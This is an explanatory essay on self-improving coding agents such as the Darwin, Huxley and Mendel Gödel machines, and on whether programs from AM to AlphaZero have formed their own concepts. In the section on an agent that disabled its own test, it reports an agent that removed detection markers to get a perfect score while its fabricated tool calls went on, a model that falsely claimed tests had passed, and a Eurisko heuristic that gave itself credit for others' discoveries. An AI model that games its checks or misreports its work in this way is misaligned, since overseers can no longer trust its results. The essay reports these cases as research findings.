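Universal search is slow because it tries programs blindly. A language model trained on human code can propose changes that are much more likely to work, and each change can then be tested to see whether it helped, without first proving that it would. Since 2025, several research groups have used this approach to build systems that rewrote parts of their own code and raised their scores, but the changes their builders describe are mostly techniques that programmers already used.

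### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proof of benefit with a score on programming tasks. Their system produces coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the program around the model that contains its prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent is deliberately simple. It has one tool for running commands and another that can display a file, create one or overwrite it completely. Each round then has five steps:

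1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It chooses one general improvement and describes it as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
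5. If the child's code runs and the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent's weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

Among agents with no children, one that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05, so the first is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the first has nine working children, and the second still has none, the two are almost equally likely. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce better descendants. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark include two that scored worse than their own parents.

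Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a solution counts as working if it passes the projects' own tests. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
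|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The archive made the largest difference. Self-modification added 10 or 11 points and made the agents better at producing new agents that worked. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

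These comparisons are limited because the scores come from subsets of the benchmarks, and choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks tends to favour one that was lucky. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, still more than twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The versions also ran for the same number of rounds but on different budgets. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

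### What the SWE-bench scores are worth

OpenAI introduced the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and withdrew its support for it in February 2026. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. This makes very high scores hard to interpret.

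The audit makes the Darwin machine's 50% a less reliable measure of how well it would handle unfamiliar code. It affects the comparison with 20% less, because both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so anything the model remembered was available to both. A better scaffold might still help the model use a solution it had seen.

Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although its search had used no Polyglot tasks. Its scaffold also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose SWE-bench score rose from 19% to 59.5%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, gained only a little more than one percentage point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but such a small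 gain is weak evidence.

### Known techniques, found again

One of the most productive changes on SWE-bench was a new way to edit files. The starting agent's editing tool could change a line only by rewriting the whole file. The 24th agent swapped this operation for one that replaces a given passage with a new one if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents built on it.

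This operation is a new primitive in the agent's representation of its work. It makes small edits much shorter to write, the kind of saving that Cao and Yang's compression condition measures. The agent could already make any edit by overwriting a file, so the primitive adds no new abilities in principle.

The primitive existed in programming before this, and even in agents that used this model. Anthropic, which trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had already described its own scaffold for the model, with an editing tool that replaces a passage only if it finds exactly one match. Its engineers had tried several ways of specifying edits and found this one the most reliable. The two inputs even have the same names in both tools. The model may have known the design from its training data or worked it out from the logs, and we can't tell which from the result.

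Other changes let the agent view part of a file, try again if its solution was empty or changed only test files, and make several attempts and have a language model pick the best. Programmers already knew these techniques too, so in Fanelli's terms they were new to the interaction but not to the field.

The final scores were also close to what people had achieved with the same model. Anthropic's scaffold, which has only two tools and a simple prompt, solved 49% of the full benchmark. On the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the Darwin machine's agent scored 50%, and the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced scored 51%. The system had thus automated a good deal of skilled engineering, starting from a deliberately simple agent.

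### An agent that disabled its own test

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix a fault in the agents. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that all the tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They hid the checking code from the agents and ran the system for 150 rounds. One agent genuinely reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers despite an instruction not to change them. The checker therefore detected no imitated tool calls, even though the fault remained.

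Such gaming was more common when agents could read the checking code. Hiding the code helped, but the agents could still rewrite the part of the program that contained the markers. A Gödel machine avoids this failure if its axioms describe the real goal correctly. A system that relies on tests has only the score to go by, and changing how the score is produced may be easier than improving at the task.

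### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin machine assumes that agents that are better at programming tasks are also better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. The measures that guided the Darwin machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent correlated only weakly with how well an agent's descendants eventually did, at 0.27 to 0.44.

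The Huxley machine instead scores an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks the clade has solved divided by the number it has attempted. Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its children solve 3 of 20. Its clade scores 8 out of 30, or 27%. Agent B solves 3 of 10 and its children solve 12 of 20, so its clade scores 50%. Selecting by the agents' own scores would favor A, while the Huxley machine is more likely to modify B. This estimate correlated with long-term success at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

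Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true long-term value of each clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent matters. This is an easier problem than the one the original Gödel machine faces, because that machine has a single lifetime and must spend part of it on proofs. The true value of a clade also depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley machine can only estimate it from existing ones.

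The best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, only two more than the better of the two earlier methods, but the search used less than half the computing time. With GPT-5, a stronger model, the agent matched the best officially checked human designs on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

### Successors in 2026

The system with the highest scores compares failures before making a change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, observe that earlier systems base each change on one failed task, although the archive records many. Their system can also compare one agent's performance on different tasks, or the performance of two agents from different lines of descent on the same task.

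Suppose an agent fails a task that requires searching, editing and testing. Any of the three abilities could be at fault. If it also fails a task that requires editing and planning, and both failures have the same cause, editing must be at fault. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely if they are sound. A comparison would be unsound if the two failures had different causes.

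The system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. That is higher than the score of GPT-5, which is more than a hundred times larger than Qwen, according to outside estimates cited by Liu and colleagues. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also lists the system at 78.3% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley machine, which used a different model.

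This is strong evidence that scaffolds leave a lot of a model's ability unused, but weaker evidence of invention. In the mathematical model behind the theorem, an agent is a fixed list of features, each right or wrong, and it improves by correcting the wrong ones until it matches an ideal program. The theorem therefore doesn't cover changes that add a new kind of feature.

### What stayed fixed

None of the three machines changes its underlying language model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Huxley machine changes how the model operates but leaves its knowledge the same. The Darwin machine could in principle rewrite a training script and produce a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because of the cost.

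They also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. The Huxley machine's main advance was a better rule for choosing parents, and the Mendel machine's was a better way to diagnose failures. People devised both, so the most important changes to the search procedure between 2025 and 2026 came from outside the systems.

Some newer systems hand over part of this work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Hyperagents*, which lets agents edit the procedure that makes the modifications. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI improves only its search policy, by replaying records of past discoveries, and leaves the coding agent unchanged. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. This is closer to what Roitblat asks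 for, since the agent adapts its set of operations to the problem.

It is harder to give a system control over its own measure of success, as the agent that removed the markers shows. By contrast, AIDE², another system from 2026, keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation that it cannot access, which makes the evaluation harder to game.

### Evidence from AI companies

Companies that train language models have begun to report how much of their research the models do. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who led each piece of work. It also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

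These findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a project can leave people waiting for another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by the middle of the year. Neither figure measures who had the ideas, since a model can lead a whole project using only standard methods, or run one whose only new idea came from a person.

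Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI research would speed itself up without more people or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further discovery in two ways. They make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable models, which then help with research. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

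direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three effects are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7, so the growth rate falls over time unless something else is added.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least roughly 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but they think the effect has been growing and don't rule out such an acceleration soon. Two of them call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model in a note for the research organisation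 METR (2026).

That effect could be strong for some kinds of research and weak for others. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that models become very good at optimising algorithms against a benchmark but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. People would then still be needed for the other kinds, for instance because the models lack taste in choosing what to try. The Darwin machine's record is consistent with this possibility, since it improved quickly where a score could guide it, but its designers chose the score and the search procedure.

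Engineers' time savings can't show whether models also contribute new techniques, so Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish more direct measures, including the share of technical advances that AI systems produce.

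## Which programs have formed concepts of their own?

It is hard to tell whether a language model has devised a concept or learned it from its training text. Older and smaller programs are easier to assess, because their builders can list what each one started with. For each program we can ask what people gave it, what it added, and who or what decided that the addition was good.

### AM and Eurisko

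In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts instead of proving theorems. Lenat wrote in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that he gave it a hundred very incomplete descriptions of concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next. AM kept a list of small tasks, such as finding a generalisation of the prime numbers, each with a rating and reasons for doing it. According to Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), the program worked on the most promising tasks first.

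If an operation on two numbers is interesting, one heuristic is to try using the same number for both. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another heuristic, for functions whose results can be ordered, such as sets by size, is to look at the inputs that give extreme results. An example is the function that lists a number's divisors. Every number above 1 has at least two divisors, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes.

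Within an hour, AM rediscovered hundreds of concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also conjectured from examples, but could not prove, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes. It applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles, finding that any angle up to 180° is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime (counting 0 and 1 as primes). A couple of its ideas were new to mathematics, but most of the others were either familiar or useless. For example, it combined "insert into a set" with "equals" to make a useless operation that checks whether x equals y and inserts the answer, true or false, into the set z.

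AM then stalled because, according to *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984), it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Rules that Lenat had written for sets were of little help in number theory. Lenat had already suggested in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980) that a program could use its heuristics to find new ones.

Lenat and Brown also explain why AM had worked at all. AM stored its concepts as short definitions in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code. John McCarthy, who defined creative solutions with the help of the chessboard puzzle, had given Lisp a mathematical basis, so a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful definition. Here is a definition of equality for lists:

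- Two lists are equal if both are empty.
- Two non-empty lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other.

If we delete the condition about first elements, the definition tests whether two lists have the same length instead of whether they are equal. AM reached the natural numbers through a change of this kind. In most notations, deleting part of a definition at random would leave something meaningless.

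The heuristics themselves lacked this advantage, because Lenat had written each as a large block of Lisp. For AM's successor, Eurisko, he developed a language that divides a heuristic among dozens of separate entries, so that small changes again tend to give meaningful results. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credits Lenat with showing that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its expressions and their meaning. When the two no longer matched, Lenat had to design a new language to restore the match.

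Eurisko had its best-known success in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that designing a single ship involves about fifty factors, such as armour, fuel and weapons. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game, and the program tested its designs in simulated battles. It won the national tournament in 1981 with a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships. Lenat reviewed its results each morning and discarded bad ideas, and he attributed about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

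Eurisko also rated its heuristics by how much they had contributed. One heuristic it generated gained nearly the highest possible rating by adding its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. The agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited the same kind of weakness more than forty years later.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, use Lenat's program as an example of AI research that relies on impressive performance without stating its theory clearly. They call AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich agreed that AM had shown novel behaviour but considered it a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Without those studies, it is hard to tell whether AM formed its own concepts, because Lenat knew the mathematics he hoped to see and some of the 250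 heuristics may have led almost directly to a known result. Removing heuristics one at a time and rerunning the program would help show how much each discovery depended on them.

### A library that grows

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, replaced AM's many rules about what is interesting with a single criterion, description length. Their system solves tasks by writing short programs, and it repeats three steps:

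1. **Solve tasks.** DreamCoder searches for programs that produce the right outputs for a few example inputs. A neural network guides the search.
2. **Extend the library.** It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that several of them share. It adds a fragment to its library of functions if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. **Train the guide.** It trains the network on tasks it has solved and on problems it makes up by combining library functions at random.

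The system can use the new functions as primitives in the next round. The second step applies a condition much like Cao and Yang's requirement that a primitive be useful enough to justify adding its definition.

Suppose DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In simplified form, its solutions are:

- double(L) = the empty list if L is empty; otherwise 2 × first(L), followed by double(rest(L))
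- lower(L) = the empty list if L is empty; otherwise first(L) − 1, followed by lower(rest(L))

The two differ only in what they do to the first element. If we replace that part with a variable f, we get a function that applies any operation to every element of a list:

- map(f, L) = the empty list if L is empty; otherwise f(first(L)), followed by map(f, rest(L))

Programmers call this function "map". With map in the library, each solution only has to specify the operation. The common part is less obvious in DreamCoder's actual code, so the system has to find it among about 10^14 ways of rewriting the solutions. Ellis and colleagues devised a compact way to store all these rewritings together, which lets the system search them in minutes.

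In one experiment, the system started with map and other standard functions, practised on 109 list problems, and added about 20 functions of its own. It learned to filter a list, used the filter to find the largest element, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, or 32 when written out in the original primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find the longer version.

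Two other experiments gave DreamCoder less to start with. In the first, the researchers took 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American exams. They gave DreamCoder numbers that obeyed each law, along with arithmetic and a few general operations on lists. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It first built operations on vectors, such as the inner product, and then a general form of the inverse-square law that covers both gravity and the force between electric charges.

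In the second experiment, DreamCoder started with a small set of primitives from the 1959 version of Lisp and 20 introductory programming exercises. It solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors. Along the way it built "fold", which combines the elements of a list into a single result, and "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two. Computer scientists had already identified fold and unfold as the most basic operations on such data, so DreamCoder rediscovered part of their theory.

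The library contributed to these results. Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with versions that could not add functions or that stored whole solutions instead. The full system solved nearly all of the new drawing and tower-building tasks, while none of the alternatives ever solved more than 60%.

But the choice of tasks determined much of what DreamCoder could find. Each set of physics data contained the quantities that appear in one law, so the researchers had already decided which quantities belonged together. Cao and Yang describe DreamCoder as a bounded version of concept invention, because people supplied the range of tasks and the means of judging solutions.

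### Libraries that language models don't use

A new function is useful only if the system goes on to use it. Two systems based on language models, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, save functions and lemmas, respectively, to use on later problems. The developers of both reported that this improved scores. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that neither system directly reused what it had learned. Indirect reuse, in which a model adapts a stored item without calling it, could not fully explain the gains either.

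The developers had relied on accuracy and on ablations, tests in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much the score falls. According to *Library Learning Doesn't*, these ablations removed too much at once. If removing the library also removes another useful step, a lower score doesn't show that the system was reusing the library.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, examined LEGO-Prover more closely and again found strong reasons for scepticism. They want future studies to observe how systems behave and to give the simpler system in each comparison the same computing budget. Building a library takes extra computation, and a plain language model might also solve more problems if it used that computation for further attempts.

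DreamCoder probably avoids this problem because it writes programs in the language its library defines and prefers short ones, so it automatically uses functions that shorten solutions. A language model already knows many functions and proof techniques, and can often write what it needs from scratch as easily as it can look it up. The Darwin Gödel Machine's new editing tool, by comparison, replaced the old way of editing, and many later agents built on it.

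### A network that adds by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and found a representation that nobody had programmed (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again from zero whenever the total reaches a fixed number. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives that number as 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

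By analysing the trained network's internal calculations, Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. It uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

An ordinary clock with 12 positions shows how this works. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and −0.5. The first identity gives

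0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

and the second gives

(−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87.

The angle with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87 is 120°, or 4 o'clock, so the calculation gets the right answer for 9 + 7 without adding the two numbers directly.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and this one. The correct answer, 4, gets 1, while 3 and 5 get 0.87. With 113 positions, the nearest wrong answers would score above 0.998, so a small error could change the result.

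Using several circles makes the answer more reliable. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes these circles as a set of "key frequencies", each with its own angle per step. Suppose a second clock turns 150° for each hour. On it, 3 and 5 score −0.87. Adding the two clocks' scores gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for 3 and 5, and at most 1 for any other number.

At first, the network only memorises the training examples. It then gradually builds the circular method while keeping the memorised answers, and finally discards them. Its accuracy on new pairs of numbers rises suddenly in this last phase, although the method began developing earlier.

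People supplied the network's design, the examples and the measure of error, but not the circles. The network could not have read about trigonometry, because its training data contained only sums. If an internal encoding can count as an idea, this one fits Benson-Tilsen's description of an "originary" idea, which arises in a system without being copied.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found transformers using either the trigonometric method, called "clock", or a different one called "pizza", which was unfamiliar to researchers but still interpretable. A network can even use several methods in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024). These findings count against Roitblat's claim that a network's structure determines its representations, if he means that the structure selects a single one.

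But the network has only a limited grasp of the method by human standards. It can't state the identities or apply them to a problem about triangles. Researchers had to work out what it was doing and express it in mathematics they already knew well. In Fanelli's terms, this is representation learning, not representation invention.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers better evidence of concepts that were new to people. Although AlphaZero learned without human games, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network encodes many concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that players did not already have.

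The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. AlphaZero searches many possible sequences of moves before it selects one. For a given position, the researchers compared the selected sequence with inferior ones and looked for a direction along which the network's activity was consistently higher in the selected sequence. They also allowed for plans that avoid something, where activity should be lower in the selected sequence. Among the directions that fit, they favoured those that used the fewest elements of the network.

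Many such directions mean nothing useful, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** Another AI system had to improve at positions that call for the concept after seeing examples of it.
- **Novelty:** The concept had to contain information that was present in the network's encoding of AlphaZero's games but missing from its encoding of games between people.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. Only about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

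The researchers then tested whether people could learn the remaining concepts. Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles. They first solved some without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the beginning, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

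In one of these positions, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to start slowly regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught the concepts entirely through examples.

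The study had only four players, so its results are weak evidence about how well people can learn these concepts. If each player's puzzles were spread evenly over the three stages, each score rests on 12 to 16 positions, and the smallest gain could come from a single extra correct answer. The preprint describes no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have improved partly because they got used to the puzzles. The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct one and did not test whether the players won more games afterwards. The 2025 version says only that the results "suggest an improvement".

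Novelty is also hard to establish. A concept may be missing from recorded human games because players know it but rarely find it worth using. The grandmasters' comments indicate that AlphaZero often combines familiar chess concepts in ways that go against human principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn which concepts to consider in each kind of position, and that AlphaZero is less restricted by such habits. Some of the novelty may therefore lie in when AlphaZero uses concepts that players already know.

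### What people still supplied

| Program | What people gave it | What judged its results | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Set concepts, Lisp, 250 heuristics | Heuristics about interest, then Lenat | A couple of ideas in mathematics |
| Eurisko | Game concepts and a language for heuristics | Simulated battles and Lenat | A winning fleet design |
| DreamCoder | Primitives and tasks | Correct outputs and description length | Nothing outside the program |
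| Modular-addition networks | Symbols, network design and examples | Error on known answers | A method unfamiliar to researchers ("pizza") |
| AlphaZero | Rules, network design and search method | The results of games | Plans that top players tended to miss |

People supplied the evaluator in all five cases, as Roitblat's argument implies. His claim that people also supply the representation is only partly right. Lenat and the DreamCoder team chose a starting language in which many useful concepts had short definitions. The networks received much less such help, since they formed their internal encodings during training, from symbols or board positions.

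AM and DreamCoder, however, produced definitions that a person or another program could use immediately, whereas researchers had to extract the networks' concepts before people or other programs could use them. For chess, the researchers also had to decide which concepts were worth teaching.

The evaluators differed in how early they could identify a good concept. DreamCoder keeps a function only if it shortens solutions the system has already found, and training strengthens an encoding only if it reduces error on the current task. AM could keep a concept because a heuristic rated it interesting, before it had any use. This let AM explore more freely, but it also spent time on unproductive concepts, such as inserting "true" or "false" into a set.

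## Have language models produced new concepts and techniques?

Nobody can list a language model's starting concepts the way Lenat could list AM's. Researchers can test whether a model goes beyond its training text by training it on one method and giving it problems that need another, or by giving it a problem that nobody has solved. In a 2025 experiment of the first kind, a small model almost never switched methods. In 2026, much larger systems produced proofs for two of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The main ideas behind those proofs seem to have come from people, but the proofs are so long and hard to read that nobody can yet say how much else in them is new.

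### Teaching one method and testing another

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, turned Boden's distinction between kinds of creativity into a mathematics test. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems from templates, along with the correct answers. Each template calls for one method, so the researchers control what a model practises. They then test the model on three kinds of problem:

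- **Exploratory:** harder versions of the practised problem. A model that has practised counting rectangles inside a regular octagon must count them inside a 12-sided figure.
- **Compositional:** problems that combine two methods the model has practised separately. A model that can find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and the roots of a polynomial, must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
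- **Transformative:** problems that look like the practised ones but need a different method, because the familiar one fails or takes far too long.

One transformative test involves counting words. For practice, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can do this by cases, since there are only six possible combinations of letters, which together give 130 words. In the test, the model must count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with n, reaching 18 for n = 5. It is easier to start with all 3ⁿ words over three letters and subtract those that use too many copies of a letter. Only three words do, each repeating one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

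Another test uses polynomials. To solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0, a model can list the fractions that could be roots and try them, which gives 3, 5 and −4/9. For x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4,

which is a quadratic equation in t⁵ (not in t², as the paper has it). Its solutions are t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, and both lead to the real root x ≈ 0.196. Like colour on the chessboard, the variable t appears nowhere in the problem but makes the solution short.

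Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Training on easier problems improved the model's accuracy on harder versions of the same problems. On logic puzzles, where the model scored 30% before this training, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 at harder levels. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points respectively. The model also became much better at each of two separate methods, but in almost all cases it still failed when a problem required both.

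Accuracy on problems that needed a new method stayed near zero in most settings. In one case, the untrained model had done unusually well on unfamiliar matrix problems, but training on familiar ones reversed this. People show a similar effect when they have practised one method so often that they overlook a shorter one.

These results show that a small model rarely abandons a method it has just practised. They are weaker evidence about the leading models, which Sun and colleagues tested on problems of increasing difficulty. Those models' accuracy also fell towards zero as the problems got harder, but a wrong answer didn't always mean that the model lacked the right method. In about 38% of the wrong answers at the easiest level, the model had found the correct answer and then changed it. DeepSeek-R1 devoted less of its text to calculation and more to guessing on hard matrix problems than on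 easy ones, even though its calculations on the hard problems were more reliable.

Success on the transformative problems wouldn't show that a model had invented a technique either. The substitution for the quintic is an old trick that may have been in the model's original training data. In Fanelli's terms, the substitution would be new to the interaction but not to mathematics.

### Can reinforcement learning add an ability?

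Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The method gives some support to the second view, because training can only strengthen attempts that succeed. The algorithm in the OMEGA experiments compares several attempts at the same problem. If a model that succeeds 3% of the time makes 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls below 0.2%, so training rarely has a success to strengthen.

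Some of the OMEGA results fit this picture. When Sun and colleagues trained the model on the four easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%. Allowing more attempts also has limits. Given 32 attempts at a problem about distributing letters among containers, leading models approached 100% at the easy levels but never succeeded at the hardest level. The hardest example was still small enough for a standard algorithm to solve by tracking only 36 states.

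The results on logic puzzles suggest the opposite. The model improved by 53 points on levels it had never practised, although nobody had shown it a worked solution.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as an ability. A language model assigns some probability to almost every possible text, so in principle it could already write any proof, much as a universal programming language can express any computable concept. Training changes which texts the model is likely to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

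That change can be very large. Suppose a solution requires five unusual steps, and the original model takes each of them one time in a hundred. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If the model can first practise on easier problems that each need only one of the steps, training can make every step likely, and so the whole solution too. But the model must also be able to combine the steps, which the small model in the compositional tests usually failed to do.

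### Why a test can't supply the representation

Fanelli explains that an ordinary test can't measure the invention of a representation, because an evaluator who states the problem in the right variables has already taken the crucial step. For example, a program told to count colours in the domino puzzle wouldn't have to discover that thinking about arrangements of dominoes was the obstacle.

Researchers could instead train a model on texts from before a known discovery, give it problems that the discovery solved, and see whether it finds the same idea. Benson-Tilsen's abandoned test with angular momentum was a version of this. Fanelli warns that traces of the discovery may remain in the data. He adds that even a success without such traces would show only that the system can recover a known idea. The experimenter also knows the missing idea and has chosen problems that it solves, and choosing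 such problems is a large part of the original achievement.

Cao and Yang imagine a more radical experiment, in which a model with no prior exposure to mathematics is shown scenes with five apples, seven chairs and three people. The experiment would test whether the model forms the concept of number and keeps using it. They wrote in July 2026 that no current system does this. The experiment would be hard to carry out with a language model, because number words occur in almost every kind of text.

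Fanelli prefers to use new problems. A researcher would assemble several tasks that become much easier once the solver abandons an obvious representation, and would not tell the system that a change is needed. The system would have to notice that it keeps failing for the same reason, propose another representation, and show that the new representation helps with several of the tasks. Judges could check the solutions immediately, but they would have to wait to see whether other people keep using the representation.

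The designer of such a test must know a better representation and keep it out of the training data. Open problems avoid this requirement because they have no known solution to leak, but nobody knows in advance whether solving one requires a new representation.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time.

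The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any of them counts as a solution. In versions A and B, the statement to be proved is that the flow always stays smooth, while in C and D it is that the flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved C and D. They described a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth outside force, and develops a singularity although its total energy stays finite.

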